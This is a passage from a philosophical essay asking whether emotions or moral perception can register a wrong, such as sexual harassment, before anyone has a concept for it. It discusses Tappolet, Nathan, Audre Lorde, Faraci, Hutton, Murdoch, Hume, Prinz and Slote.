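Tappolet restricts her argument to basic emotions, such as fear, disgust, sadness and anger. She finds it plausible that the same account applies to indignation and pride, which philosophers often take to involve normative judgments, but leaves the question open.

The argument that an emotion can be about an unnamed wrong depends more on indignation than on fear. A woman who fears her employer represents him as dangerous, but he could be dangerous without having wronged anyone. If she is indignant at him, she represents what he did as unjust.

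Anger, which is on Tappolet's list, does not seem able to take indignation's place. The anger that most plausibly needs no moral concepts is the kind Friedrich finds in toddlers and in people who kick vending machines, and it has no moral content. Anger at an insult has moral content, but it also seems to draw on ideas about respect. In general, it is harder to believe that a person without any moral concepts could feel the emotions that are better evidence of a wrong.

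Tappolet prefers the view that emotions have "their own language", so that even when a belief causes an emotion, the emotion represents things in its own analogue way. She considers conceding that some emotions have conceptual content, including indignation based on a judgment that a decision is unjust. She decides against this partly because fear of a storm one can see would then have little in common with fear of a storm one has heard about on the radio. She calls her view an empirical hypothesis and says that, as a philosopher, she can only hope it turns out to be right.

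Even if the hypothesis is true, indignation that rests on a judgment of injustice comes after that judgment, so it cannot be the first sign of a wrong. An outlaw emotion could be the first sign only if it arose from something simpler, such as the sight of a man's smile or the feel of his hand.

### The conceptualist reply

Conceptualists hold that concepts shape human experience from the start. John McDowell, the best-known conceptualist, argues that a person without a word for a shade of color can still think of it as *that shade*. She needs only the general concept of a shade and the ability to recognize this one again, at least for a short time. Tappolet replies that she can think *that shade* only because she has already seen it, so the experience must come before the concept.

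Mitchell (2020), in *On the Non-Conceptual Content of Affective-Evaluative Experience*, thinks McDowell's answer works just as well for value. A newcomer to art whose only evaluative concepts are *beautiful* and *pretty* may feel that Van Gogh's *Starry Night* and the *Mona Lisa* are beautiful in different ways. By that answer, if she can recognize "that kind of beauty" later, she has a concept of it.

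Conceptualists could extend this to wrongs. Raquel might think of what the stranger did as *that kind of thing* and recognize it when it happens to a friend. She would then have a concept of the wrong without a word for it. A conceptualist can therefore agree that a feeling came before the phrase "sexual harassment" but hold that the person already had some concept of the wrong when she felt it.

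In the German article *Gefühle und der begriffliche Raum des menschlichen Lebens* ("Emotions and the conceptual space of human life"), Demmerling (2021) develops a version of conceptualism for emotions. He argues that to have an emotion is to grasp its content, and that this takes concepts, though he does not think emotions are made of concepts. A frightened climber below a rock face, with a pounding heart and weak knees, grasps the danger *diffusely*. He grasps it *explicitly* when he tells himself that he is afraid, which requires the sort of concepts people use in judgments. The diffuse grasp requires only what Demmerling calls *phenomenal concepts*, which concern how something looks or feels and which a person can apply only while it is present.

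Demmerling holds that to have a concept in the full sense, a person must be able to tell things apart, correct her own mistakes and apply the concept to different objects. Without the requirement about mistakes, even iron would have concepts, since it reacts differently to damp and dry surroundings by rusting. But he allows that less demanding concepts need not meet all these conditions. His phenomenal concepts then look much like Tappolet's nonconceptual content under another name, so he concedes most of the opposing view.

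They still disagree about how much acquiring a language changes the mind. Demmerling believes that it transforms a person's whole mental life, including what she perceives and feels, and leaves no part of it independent of concepts. If he is right, we can learn little from pigeons and infants about what an adult such as Carmita Wood felt.

### How a feeling without concepts could support a judgment

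It is not obvious how an emotion with nonconceptual content could give anyone a reason to believe something. On one influential view, reasons support a belief the way premises support a conclusion, and premises are made up of concepts.

Tappolet rejects this view. She is also dissatisfied with the main alternative, which holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Her reasons are that people fear harmless spiders and fail to fear climate change, and that a person may have no access to whatever makes her emotions reliable. Tappolet instead adapts a proposal by the philosopher Arnon Cahen. Someone who sees a mug as graspable finds it appropriate to grasp it, without inferring this from anything else. Similarly, someone who is afraid of a storm finds it compelling to get out of its way. Once she has learned the relevant concepts, she also finds it compelling to judge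 the storm fearsome.

Tappolet admits that this leaves a puzzle, since finding something compelling is a psychological fact and having a reason is a normative one. The proposal is also limited, because a person can go from fear to judging that a storm is fearsome only after she has learned the concept of fearsomeness. A woman without the concept of sexual harassment has not learned to go from her anger to judging that a man harassed her.

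A woman who has no concept of the wrong done to her can still judge that the act was not ok, since any adult has the concepts for that. Silva (2024), in *Chapter 13*, a commentary on Tappolet's work, holds that anger may support this belief even if she also thinks the act was a compliment. Silva adds that emotions may carry information that goes beyond people's concepts, which are likely to be biased in an oppressive society. But if she lacks the concepts needed to form a belief from such information, it cannot yet support that belief and can only make her curious for now.

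Mitchell is more pessimistic about such feelings. He describes someone who knows nothing of the sublime in art and sees Caspar David Friedrich's *Wanderer above the Sea of Fog* for the first time. The painting moves her, but she can say only that it is unlike anything else she has seen. She could not recognize the same quality elsewhere, so she lacks even the concept of *that kind of value*. Mitchell concludes that her feeling represents the painting's value nonconceptually and therefore cannot justify a judgment that the painting is sublime. He adds that people often find such experiences troubling and may protect themselves by deciding that the object does not deserve their attention. Someone uneasy about how her boss treats her could dismiss the feeling in the same way.

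### Audre Lorde on the subway

Nathan gives emotions a larger role. She argues that they can provide *preconceptual moral awareness*, the ability to pick out instances of a wrong and grasp some of its important features without yet having a full concept of it.

Nathan's model is Aristotle's account of moral education. Children learn by practice to feel pity, anger or indignation in the right situations, and only later learn why those feelings are appropriate. In the meantime they can see that a new situation resembles earlier ones and calls for the same response. She thinks adults often learn in this order too.

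Allan Gibbard's young child, who is outraged when one child hits another, is at an early stage of this process. If someone asked her why the hitting was wrong, she might just repeat that it was, and she might be confused to hear that it is sometimes permissible to hit a violent person to subdue him. Nathan also cites experiments that found early forms of guilt in toddlers. But the child could have a concept of wrongness without being able to explain why hitting is wrong, and many adults could not explain it either. She is also unlikely to be ahead of her community, because adults disapprove of hitting and tell children so.

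Nathan's most detailed example comes from the writer Audre Lorde. When Lorde was three, her mother found her a seat on the subway next to a woman in a fur hat. The woman stared at her and jerked her coat away from Lorde's snowsuit. Lorde assumed there was a roach on the seat and pulled her snowsuit away too. Then she realized the woman did not want the coat to touch *her*. Some time later a man looked at her in a way that reminded her of the woman, and she knew she was seeing the same thing, though she had "no language to name it".

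Nathan's argument depends on the later encounter. On the subway, Lorde's distress might have been about that one woman. When she recognized the look on another face, she was responding to something the two people shared. But McDowell and Mitchell treat the ability to recognize a property again as a sign that a person has a concept of it, so by their standard her awareness was already conceptual. Nathan points to experiments in which infants and pigeons sorted things without using language. These show that sorting does not require criteria that anyone can state, but they do not show that it requires no concepts. In Deigh's terms, which describe the case more precisely, Lorde was sensible of racial hatred before she could reason about it.

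It is less clear that Lorde felt it as a wrong. She secretly checked her snow pants for something on them, and was afraid to speak to her mother because "I don't know what I've done". She had noticed the woman's revulsion, which was a large part of what made the episode wrong, but she took it to mean that something was wrong with her. Lorde does write that she was angry as a child without knowing why, and this anger may have been closer to a sense of injustice. On the subway, though, she seems to have detected the woman's hatred without blaming her for it.

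Nathan acknowledges that Lorde described all this as an adult, and that as a child she might have recognized only deliberate acts of hatred. The example also differs from a case of an unnamed wrong because adults around Lorde had words for racial hatred, even if she did not.

### How the suppliants persuade the king

The daughters of Danaus are a better test, because nobody in Argos has the concept they need. When they ask for protection, King Pelasgus asks whether they hate their suitors or are describing a wrong. They call the men's behavior *hubris*, but as a legal term this covered jeering at people and taking their property as well as sexual offenses, so he learns little from it. He replies that nobody can oppose the men's claim if Egyptian law gives them power over the women. Appealing to a general rule against violence would not help much either, because the women would first have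 to show that forcing a woman to marry is relevantly like assaulting her.

Instead, the women ask the king to see them as a heifer that wolves have chased up among steep crags, lowing to her herdsman for help. This recalls the myth of Io, a young woman of Argos whom Zeus pursued. Hera turned her into a heifer and sent a gadfly to drive her across the earth. The king already regards Io as an innocent victim, and Nathan argues that the comparison leads him to see the women in the same way and to pity them. Aristotle defines pity as pain at undeserved suffering, so when the king pities the women, he perceives that they are suffering unjustly, without anyone having to state a principle that covers both cases. By the final act, the king is telling the suitors' herald that he may take the women only if they are willing.

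This is a plausible account of how people convey a wrong they cannot define. They find a case that the listener already thinks is terrible and get him to feel the resemblance. But he will respond to whatever the two cases have in common, which may not be the unnamed wrong. Nathan allows that the king may have grasped only that it is wrong for suitors to hound women in this way, and not that forced marriage is wrong. A bride whose father quietly hands her over to a man she does not want is not being chased, so the image of wolves would do little to convey the wrong done to her. The king is also under pressure from more than pity, since in the play the women threaten to hang themselves from the statues of the gods.

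The women do not reliably recognize the wrong in other cases. Nathan notes that they keep calling on Zeus for help, although he is the predator in the story they have chosen. The play leaves it unclear whether Io consented, but one might expect these women, of all people, to ask.

### From "not ok" to "harassment"

Mitchell considers how specific a nonconceptual feeling can be. The newcomer's response to Friedrich's painting might represent its sublimity, some other definite value, or only that the painting is good in some way. He favors the most specific possibility because, once she has learned about the sublime, she may think back to the painting and find that her reaction now makes sense, without feeling that she is forcing the new concept onto it.

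The "click" that Karen Sauvigné remembered seems to have been an experience of this kind. But Mitchell has to assume that her memory is reasonably faithful to the original experience. That is in doubt when someone has just acquired a new concept, because an interpretation can come easily and still be new.

A less specific content is enough to explain Raquel's case. Her anger presents what the man did as an offense, and her other knowledge supplies the details. She felt a hand, turned and saw a stranger smile, and she has ordinary concepts for all of that. Nathan mentions a Holocaust survivor who described a death march without naming it. She told an interviewer in August 1946 about a route "bordered with corpses", the bodies of men who had been shot. Her account is very specific, but its detail comes from what she saw and from common words, and emotion need not have supplied any of it.

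Raquel lacks a sense of which other acts belong with this one. Silva observes that the offenses women grouped together as sexual harassment could take extremely different forms, and that seeing what they had in common was a breakthrough in understanding. A leer, a grope and a threat of dismissal look different, and they may also feel different, since one may frighten a woman and another partly flatter her. If Raquel sorted acts by feeling alone, she would leave out some real cases of harassment and include the visually impaired man groping his way through the dark.

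Recognizing what kind of wrong has occurred also makes it easier to discover a mistake. If Raquel believes that the man harassed her, she knows what would count against her belief, such as evidence that he could not see her. A vague sense of alarm is harder to check. Mitchell describes a child who feels uneasy at someone's devious smile but cannot yet identify insincerity. Her unease may well be a response to the insincerity, but shyness or a toothache could also make a smile look odd. She cannot find out whether she has detected insincerity until she has some idea of what it is.

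The judgment "this is harassment" also implies that the man is at fault. If he is the woman's boss, it suggests that her successor may be at risk and that the employer should act. Raquel's vaguer judgment that "something is not ok" implies none of this, and leaves open even whether the problem is with him or with her.

Many people who suffer an unnamed wrong probably know more than Raquel and less than the activists who coined the phrase. Lorde recognized the look when she saw it again, although she could not have said what it was. Nathan's account is most convincing for people in that position. They can warn each other about a particular man, or avoid a particular kind of job, before they can explain the danger to anyone who has not felt it.

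## Can people see that something is wrong without a concept for it?

Lorde noticed the revulsion of the woman on the subway by looking at her. Some philosophers think people can become aware of moral matters through perception in much the same way. If they are right, a person might see that an act is wrong even if nobody has taught her a concept for that kind of act.

In an example from the philosopher Lawrence Blum, John and Joan are sitting on a subway train, and a woman in her thirties is standing near them with two fairly full shopping bags. John knows she is there but pays her little attention. Joan is distinctly aware that the woman is uncomfortable. Blum says Joan perceives a morally relevant value in the situation that John does not.

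*Attentional Moral Perception* (Vance and Werner, 2022) distinguishes two theories of what people like Joan are doing. According to *contentful moral perception*, a morally skilled person's experience can itself present an act as cruel or wrong, just as it presents a coat as red. According to *attentional moral perception*, which Vance and Werner favor, experience need only present ordinary facts, such as the woman's discomfort, but people's attention tends to go to the facts that make an act right or wrong.

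### Cruelty and Scots pines

A skilled forester may see that a tree is a Scots pine without working it out from the bark and needles. Hutton (2023), in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, uses this comparison to explain the contentful theory, which holds that a morally skilled person can see or hear an action as cruel. The usual example comes from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who imagined someone rounding a corner and finding young hoodlums setting fire to a cat. Harman wrote that this person can *see* that the act is wrong and does not need to conclude it.

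In *Doubts about Moral Perception*, Väyrynen (2017) presents but rejects an argument for taking such talk literally. Suppose that Norma and Alex both watch the hoodlums. Norma is revolted, and the act immediately strikes her as bad. Alex cannot feel empathy, but he can tell from the cat's behavior that it is in distress, and he uses the moral norms he knows to work out that the act is bad. They see and hear the same things, yet their experiences differ. A defender of the contentful theory would say that Norma perceives the badness and Alex does not.

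In *Moral Perception Defended*, Audi (2015) holds that if people perceive moral properties, this is a reason to think that moral judgments express beliefs, since perceptual beliefs are "paradigms of cognition". On Audi's account, someone who sees a thief violently seize an old man's wallet perceives the wrong *by* perceiving the facts that make it wrong, and a felt sense of wrongdoing blends with the sight. As Väyrynen reads him, Audi does not claim that wrongness has to appear in visual experience the way color does.

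Väyrynen objects that the facts making an act wrong are often too complex for anyone to perceive them all. A visitor to Wood's laboratory might have seen a professor brush against an assistant while reaching for some papers. But the visitor could not have seen how often he did such things or how much power he had over her job, which were part of what made this wrong.

Another objection is that wrong acts do not look alike in the way that pines do. A fraud, for example, does not resemble a beating. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* reports the philosopher Justin McBrayer's reply that many things people can see, such as cars, do not look the same to everyone. However, the different views of a car all depend on its shape, and wrong acts have nothing so obvious in common. Some defenders of moral perception therefore concentrate on thick properties such as rudeness,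 which are closer to what people can see and hear. This helps less with an unnamed wrong, because nobody has yet learned which sights and sounds belong together.

Critics also argue that people can perceive only what affects their senses, and wrongness doesn't seem to cause anything. McBrayer answers that this depends on what moral properties are. If they resemble colors, or are identical with natural properties such as causing pain, then people are in causal contact with them. Even if they are neither, an act can't change morally without changing in some natural respect, so it is no accident that wrongness is present when someone sees the facts it depends on. This last reply shows that wrongness is reliably present, but not that people can recognize it. For most of history, people looking at water didn't know they were looking at H2O.

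A further problem is that people who fail to see a wrong usually have normal eyesight. Toribio (2024), in *Seeing Wrongness*, observes that most replies to such objections require the perceiver to have some background information already. On these replies, whether people can see an unnamed wrong depends on what information they need.

### Does seeing a wrong require moral knowledge?

Werner (2019), in *Which Moral Properties Are Eligible for Perceptual Awareness?*, imagines Esther, who sees Lenny berating Mary while Mary cries. Esther immediately believes that this is wrong. Her moral perception is *impure* if she sees it as wrong only because her earlier belief that people shouldn't berate each other influenced her experience. It is *pure* if her experience does not depend on any earlier moral belief. Pure moral perception would let people discover wrongs that their existing moral beliefs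 had not prepared them to see.

Faraci (2015), in *A Hard Look at Moral Perception*, argues that moral perception cannot be a source of knowledge on its own. He starts with a non-moral case. A bus cuts off Norm and Vera's car, Vera scowls, and Norm sees that she is angry. Even if Norm literally sees her anger, he does so by seeing her scowl, since he would still "see" anger if she were only acting. So his perception gives him knowledge only if he knows that scowls are a sign of anger.

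Faraci then applies the same test to Harman's cat. If the cat were a convincing animatronic and the fire a hologram, a passer-by would still see the act as wrong, though no animal would be suffering. Faraci concludes that people perceive wrongness by way of non-moral features. To gain knowledge in this way, they must know a *moral bridge principle* that connects those features with wrongness, such as the principle that causing suffering is wrong.

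The passer-by might have learned this principle through perception, by noticing that wrongness and suffering tend to occur together. But to perceive wrongness on those earlier occasions, he would have needed some other bridge principle. To avoid an endless regress, he must have acquired at least one principle other than through perception. Faraci allows a possible exception for views that link moral concepts to non-moral ones by definition, since on those views seeing suffering and seeing wrongness might be the same experience.

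Sarah McGrath, who defends moral perception, offers an apparent counterexample. Alice believes on the authority of scripture that homosexuality is wrong. She gets to know Bob and Chuck, the couple next door, and gradually comes to believe that there is nothing wrong with their relationship, though she has learned no fact about them that would make it permissible by her own principles. Faraci replies that two heterosexual method actors preparing for a role would have changed her mind just as well. This shows that Alice was responding to what she observed of the couple, but not that she already knew a principle that made those observations relevant. To argue that she did, Faraci relies on his general claim that nobody can gain knowledge of one thing from another without knowing how they are connected.

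Werner denies this claim in *Moral Perception without (Prior) Moral Knowledge* (2018). He can easily tell a piano from an acoustic guitar by ear because his auditory system uses differences in tone and timbre, though he has no beliefs about those differences. People similarly learn to see chairs through long experience, which reinforces some of their perceptions and corrects others. Esther's perceptual system could likewise use Mary's tears and Lenny's shouting to recognize wrongness, even if she believed no principle about berating people.

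Faraci's reply, *Moral Perception and the Reliability Challenge*, accepts for the sake of argument that Werner is right about this, but asks why such a system should be reliable about morality. Suppose Sam judges by intuition that burning a cat is wrong, while Diane's perceptual system makes the same connection without her noticing. If both merely absorbed the connection from their culture, and culture is a poor guide to morality, then neither knows that the act is wrong, even though Diane's connection is perceptual.

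Learning from other people's feedback poses a serious difficulty for the idea that people can perceive unnamed wrongs. A child who calls a table a chair will soon be corrected. But when Lou Edelman, the mail clerk, treated her boss's touching her as an offense, the personnel office warned her that she could be sued. Someone whose perception is trained by such feedback will learn to overlook what the community overlooks. She would need another source of correction, such as her own distress or the reactions of others in her position.

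Faraci's argument still leaves open that people can perceive a wrong without a concept of that particular kind of wrong, because he claims only that they need some moral knowledge. Raquel may know that strangers should not grab each other. If so, she could see, even through impure perception, that the man who squeezed her body did something wrong.

The philosopher Elijah Chudnoff points out that someone can see that a car is next to a fire hydrant, but needs to know the law to recognize that it is parked illegally. Werner concludes that people may be able to perceive that something counts against an act, but probably not that the act is wrong all things considered. A waitress might therefore perceive something bad in the way her boss touches her. But sexual harassment at work also involves his power to fire her, which, like the parking law, she can't see.

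### Quick judgments that feel like seeing

Väyrynen thinks that people who "see" wrongness are making a quick, habitual judgment. He compares them to Marie, a trained physicist who sees a trail of vapor in a cloud chamber and knows at once that a proton has gone by. The experience may come with a feeling of conviction, but it doesn't follow that protons are part of what she visually experiences. Her training has made the step from the trail to the proton automatic. Norma's moral training may have done the same for the step from seeing a cat being burned to judging that burning it is bad, and her revulsion makes the judgment feel immediate.

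This explanation covers more cases than the contentful theory. A photograph of a child living on the street can strike people as showing something bad, and so can a verbal description or an imagined scene. People seem to use the same ability in all these cases, although in some of them they do not perceive the situation. The contentful theory would need a separate explanation for the cases without perception. Its defenders can reply that they claimed only that *some* moral beliefs come from perception, but their account is then more complicated.

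Väyrynen also considers what people do when they doubt a moral reaction. If they suspect that an act only seems wrong, they usually try to imagine it from another point of view or look for a relevant fact they have missed. This is how people check a judgment, whereas they check a suspected optical illusion by looking more closely or measuring the lines.

Väyrynen's view may allow that people can respond to an unnamed wrong in this way. Nobody could recognize the trail of a proton before physicists had the concept, but he allows that some of these quick transitions are more like recognizing a pattern that one can't describe. A buyer, for example, may find a used-car salesman untrustworthy without being able to say what is wrong with him. The buyer's case is closer to Lorde's experience than Marie's is, and it suggests that people can recognize an unnamed wrong whether or not such recognition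 counts as perception.

### What people notice

The attentional theory avoids most of these difficulties because it does not require anyone to perceive wrongness. Vance and Werner say that attention is sensitive to *moral difference-makers*, the features that make a moral difference in a particular situation. The color red usually has no moral importance, but a red traffic light does when a driver has just run it and hit a pedestrian. They claim that this sensitivity explains how good people notice what others overlook and recognize that a situation calls for moral thought, and why they make fewer mistakes about things like suffering. They also claim that changing what people attend to can change their moral judgments and decisions.

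Vance and Werner cite several kinds of experiments. In one, Gantman and Van Bavel flashed words on a screen for 40 to 50 milliseconds, barely long enough to see them. Participants identified moral words such as "justice" and "victim" more often than other words of similar length and frequency. In another, Anderson and colleagues paired neutral faces with descriptions of behavior, such as throwing a chair at a classmate or helping an old lady across the street. They later showed a different face to each eye, which makes people alternate between seeing one and seeing the other. Faces that had been paired with bad behavior stayed visible for longer.

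Toribio argues that these results have more to do with memory than with perception. Reading a word brings related words to mind, so people recognize "nurse" faster after reading "doctor". The moral words in the experiment were all related in this way. When Firestone and Scholl repeated the experiment with words about fashion and transportation, they found the same effect. The result for faces may reflect a general tendency to attend to and remember negative information.

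Neither experiment could show that people detect wrongs before they have words for them. The first used moral words as stimuli, and participants in the second learned from captions who had behaved badly.

The studies of generosity are more useful here, because they did not depend on moral vocabulary. Teoh and colleagues asked people to accept or reject divisions of money between themselves and an anonymous partner. When participants had only a second and a half to decide, their generosity depended strongly on whether they looked first at their own payoff or at the other person's. In some trials, the experimenters randomly chose which payoff participants saw first, and this also affected their choices. When participants had ten seconds, where they looked first had no effect. So attention can influence how people treat each other, at least when they are in a hurry.

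Attention can also help people avoid noticing what they are doing. Hochman and colleagues asked participants to report which side of a screen had more dots, but sometimes paid them for choosing a particular side whether or not it was correct. On trials where cheating could pay, participants looked less at the places where dots were missing, where they could have seen the right answer.

Toribio thinks the attentional theory needs to explain what directs attention. She suggests that attention depends on how readily different pieces of information come to mind, and that in prejudiced people this is organized around categories such as race and gender. Someone who sincerely believes in equality may therefore treat a colleague unfairly without noticing. If she is right, a community without a concept for a wrong may also have trained its members to attend to other things when that wrong happens.

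### Tolstoy at the execution

Hutton accepts that attention does much of what Vance and Werner say it does, but argues that it cannot explain how people know that anything is wrong. A racist remark may use coded language that a listener can recognize only if he knows its history, which he will not learn by listening more closely. More fundamentally, a person can notice every non-moral fact about an act without being aware that it is wrong, so she needs some further ability to recognize the wrongness from those facts.

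Hutton also argues that attention cannot explain *moral conversions*, in which an experience leads someone to a moral belief that contradicts her earlier ones. His example is Leo Tolstoy, who as a young man believed that capital punishment could be justified because it served the progress of society. Then he watched an execution in Paris. He recalls in *A Confession* that when he saw heads parted from bodies and heard them thump into the box, he understood "not just with my intellect but with my whole being" that no theory of progress could justify it.

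Tolstoy already knew what a guillotine does. If a friend had reminded him during an argument about progress that severed heads make a noise when they fall, he would not have thought it much of an objection. Hutton therefore argues that if the execution had only drawn Tolstoy's attention to such facts, he should have applied his theory of progress to them and gone on believing it.

Hutton thinks the missing ability is emotional. Tolstoy's horror and repugnance presented the execution as wrong, and he gave up his theory because it conflicted with what he felt. Unlike perception, emotions can respond to what a person remembers, imagines or has read, and so to facts she cannot see. They also direct attention. Someone angered by a remark will look harder at the speaker, and may calm down when she notices his wry smile. Hutton therefore believes emotional sensitivity explains the patterns of attention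 that Vance and Werner describe.

A defender of the attentional theory could reply that Tolstoy presumably already believed that it is terrible to kill a helpless person, but had let his theory of progress outweigh that belief. Seeing the execution may have made him give the killing more weight. Hutton mentions philosophers who would explain all apparent conversions as applications of beliefs people already hold, and calls this undesirably ad hoc. He is probably right that it doesn't explain every case, but it is plausible for Tolstoy, whose theory excused something he would otherwise have condemned.

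Defenders of the contentful theory can instead reply that Tolstoy saw the wrongness of the execution. Hutton grants that this would explain Tolstoy's conversion, but says there is no good evidence that such experiences exist. The difference between Norma and Alex, for example, could lie entirely in how they feel. He notes that Vance and Werner have made a positive case for contentful perception in unpublished work, so the question is still open.

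Appealing to emotion does not solve Faraci's problem either, and he says his argument applies to emotional states as well. Hutton claims only that *virtuous* people tend to have fitting emotions, and he says this depends on their upbringing. A community that has never recognized a wrong is unlikely to bring up its children to be angry about it. People can easily feel horror at an execution without much training, but many unnamed wrongs are far less dramatic.

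### Murdoch's mother-in-law

By contrast, the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch thought that people come to see better morally partly by finding better words. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), she imagines a woman who thinks that her son has married beneath him. The woman finds her daughter-in-law good-hearted but unpolished, undignified and tiresomely juvenile, though she always treats the girl perfectly. Murdoch supposes that the daughter-in-law has since emigrated or died, so the mother-in-law has no new behavior to observe. But the mother-in-law suspects that she is being snobbish and jealous, and tells herself, "Let me look again." Gradually she comes to see the girl as refreshingly simple, spontaneous and delightfully youthful.

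She isn't perceiving in the ordinary sense, since there is nobody in front of her. Väyrynen can accept that people learn to see the same behavior in a different light without accepting that they literally perceive moral properties. The example is closer to the view of Ratajczyk (2023), who argues in *Moral Perception as Imaginative Apprehension* that moral perception involves apprehending reality through imagination, not just registering properties such as wrongness.

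The mother-in-law already knows the words she needs and only has to replace "undignified" with "spontaneous". The victim of an unnamed wrong can try the same exercise and find that every available word makes the description worse. Connie Korbel did something similar when she told herself that one "can't blame a guy for trying", and it left her with a *less* accurate view of the restaurant owner. Murdoch recognizes that a kinder description can be self-deception and stipulates that love or justice moves her character, but Korbel was being generous too.

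The example does leave some room for seeing that comes before words. The mother-in-law decides to look again before she has found a better description, because she suspects the one she has is unfair. The Ithaca group was in a similar position when it rejected its first terms before it had a replacement.

### What someone might see of an unnamed wrong

These theories make different predictions about a place like Korbel's restaurant, where the bartenders had noticed how the owner behaved and invented excuses for her to get away.

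The attentional theory describes the bartenders well. Like Joan on the subway, they could notice a woman's discomfort and help her without a view about what kind of wrong it was. The theory predicts that people in such a place will differ mainly in what they notice, and that some will have made many relevant observations before they learn a concept that connects them. It does not predict that they will think anyone has been wronged, unless they also have moral beliefs or emotions that lead them to that conclusion.

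If people can perceive wrongness but need moral knowledge to do so, the bartenders could have seen the owner's behavior as wrong under some general principle, such as that one shouldn't pester people who want to be left alone. They would miss any wrong their principles didn't cover. After they learned the concept of sexual harassment, the same scene might look different to them, as a wood looks different to someone who has learned to recognize pines. Väyrynen would expect much the same change but describe it as a faster and more confident judgment.

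Pure moral perception would let people see the most wrongs without having concepts for them. A bartender could see that the owner was wronging Korbel even if all the bartender's beliefs about men and waitresses implied that it was harmless. But he would have needed to learn to see this, and the people around him were unlikely to teach him, though he might have learned from watching Korbel's face.

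## Does the feeling of wrongness come before the concept of wrongness?

Nearly everyone discussed so far, including the bartender who watched Korbel's face, already knew that some things are wrong and lacked only a more specific concept. Small children are the exception. Sentimentalists think the general concept of wrongness comes from feeling. If they are right, it is unsurprising that people sometimes feel angry or distressed before they have a new moral concept, because they acquired their first one the same way. But sentimentalists disagree about how feeling produces moral concepts, and some think much more than feeling is required.

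### Hutcheson and Hume

The eighteenth-century philosopher Francis Hutcheson argued that people have a *moral sense*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) explains that he used "sense" for any disposition of the mind to receive ideas from objects independently of the will. Someone who watches a kind act cannot choose whether to find it agreeable, just as she cannot choose which colors she sees when she opens her eyes. Her response is "antecedent to any opinions of advantage or loss" to herself. Hutcheson thought the moral sense was innate, citing how small children respond to actions, but he did not think moral ideas were.

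Hutcheson holds that people have the capacity to respond before they have any moral idea, and that they respond before any thought of self-interest. In his theory, the response and the idea come together, since to respond is to receive the idea, so no one feels that something is wrong without having an idea of wrongness. Cowan, in *Epistemic Sentimentalism and Epistemic Reason-Responsiveness*, suggests that Hutcheson can also be read as holding that emotions justify evaluative beliefs without support from other beliefs.

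In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* and the next section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume argues that reason cannot discover vice. He says that someone who examines a willful murder will find only motives, passions and actions, and won't find the vice until he notices his own feeling of disapproval. Hume also describes an oak seedling that grows up and kills its parent tree. The seedling stands in the same relation to its parent as a child who commits parricide, but nobody blames the seedling. Hume concludes that morality is "more properly felt than judg'd of".

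According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume held that people often have to reason a good deal about the facts before they have the feeling, and that the verdict then comes from the feeling. But he describes the verdict in two ways. In one passage, the feeling itself "constitutes our praise or admiration", and people do not infer that a character is virtuous from the fact that it pleases them. In another, a person who calls an action vicious *means* that she has a feeling of blame. The second account requires her to be able to think about her own feeling, while the first requires only that she have it.

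Hume also denies that every unpleasant feeling about a person is a moral one. Wine and music give different kinds of pleasure, which is why nobody calls wine harmonious. A feeling is moral only when someone considers a character in general, without reference to her own interest. Hume admits that this is hard, since people tend to confuse an enemy's opposition with real villainy. It is also hard for the victim of an unnamed wrong, because her own interests are involved. By Hume's standard, Connie Korbel's dread of her weekly shifts was not yet moral disapproval of the restaurant owner. The women who listened to her at the speak-out were better placed to feel moral disapproval, because he had never bothered them.

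People reach this general view by correcting their feelings when others contradict them. Some of Raquel's friends would contradict her, since what the stranger did excited them. Hume could answer that the general view includes a man's effects on everyone around him, and that Raquel's unease is one of those effects. But her friends would have to notice her unease and take it seriously before it could change what they felt.

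### Prinz on blame

The philosopher Jesse Prinz thinks the concept of wrong is made up of dispositions to blame. He holds that emotions are perceptions of bodily changes, and that each represents whatever it has the function of detecting. A *moral sentiment* is a lasting disposition to respond to some kind of action with blaming emotions, such as anger and contempt toward others or guilt toward oneself. When an act triggers the disposition, the resulting emotion is the moral judgment. Eggers (2022) explains in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement* that Prinz considers such a response both necessary and sufficient for a moral judgment.

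On this view, feeling clearly comes first. If Raquel is disposed to be angry at strangers who grab people, then her anger at the man is already a judgment that he did wrong, and she needs no word for what he did. A flash of temper caused only by tiredness would not count as such a judgment.

However, Prinz also says that an action is wrong if some observer has a sentiment of disapproval toward it, and right if some observer has a sentiment of approval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nearly everything is then both right and wrong. A more cautious version would say the stranger's act was wrong for Raquel and right for any friend who approved of it. But then Raquel's anger reveals nothing her friends have missed. She could be mistaken about what she is disposed to feel, but she would correct that mistake by introspection, which is an odd way to find out whether the stranger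 wronged her.

Prinz's equation of emotion and judgment also does not fit people who distrust their emotions. Jaggar's isolated women are angry or afraid and believe they are overreacting. On Prinz's account they have judged that someone wronged them, but they are unsure of this.

### Slote on what "wrong" refers to

Michael Slote bases morality on empathy instead of blame. When an observer sees one person being kind to another, she catches some of the kind person's warmth, and Slote says this feeling is moral approval. When she sees someone act heartlessly, she feels a chill, and this is disapproval. Slote then uses these feelings to explain what moral words refer to.

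Slote adapts an idea from the philosopher Saul Kripke. People first picked out heat by the sensation it gives them, and scientists later found that the motion of molecules causes that sensation. The sensation *fixes the reference* of the word "heat", meaning that it settles which property the word stands for, but it is not part of what heat is. A fire would be just as hot if nobody could feel it. Slote holds that "wrong" similarly refers to whatever causes the empathic chill. Since an agent's coldness causes this chill in observers, he concludes that an action is wrong if and only if it shows a lack of full empathic concern for others. Roughley and Schramme (2015), in *On Moral Sentimentalism*, point out that in one sense this makes his view of moral properties not sentimentalist at all, because emotions pick out the property without being part of it.

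Slote's theory has the welcome implication that an act can be wrong before anyone has named it. What the professor did to Carmita Wood was wrong before anyone had a phrase for it, and would have been wrong even if everyone at Cornell had been indifferent, in the same way that fires were hot before anyone had a theory of heat. Thompson (2020), in *Moral Value, Response-Dependence, and Rigid Designation*, makes a similar point about slavery, which was immoral no matter how many people thought it permissible. On Slote's theory, a feeling can also be the first sign of a wrong, just as a person may feel that a stove is hot before learning anything else about it.

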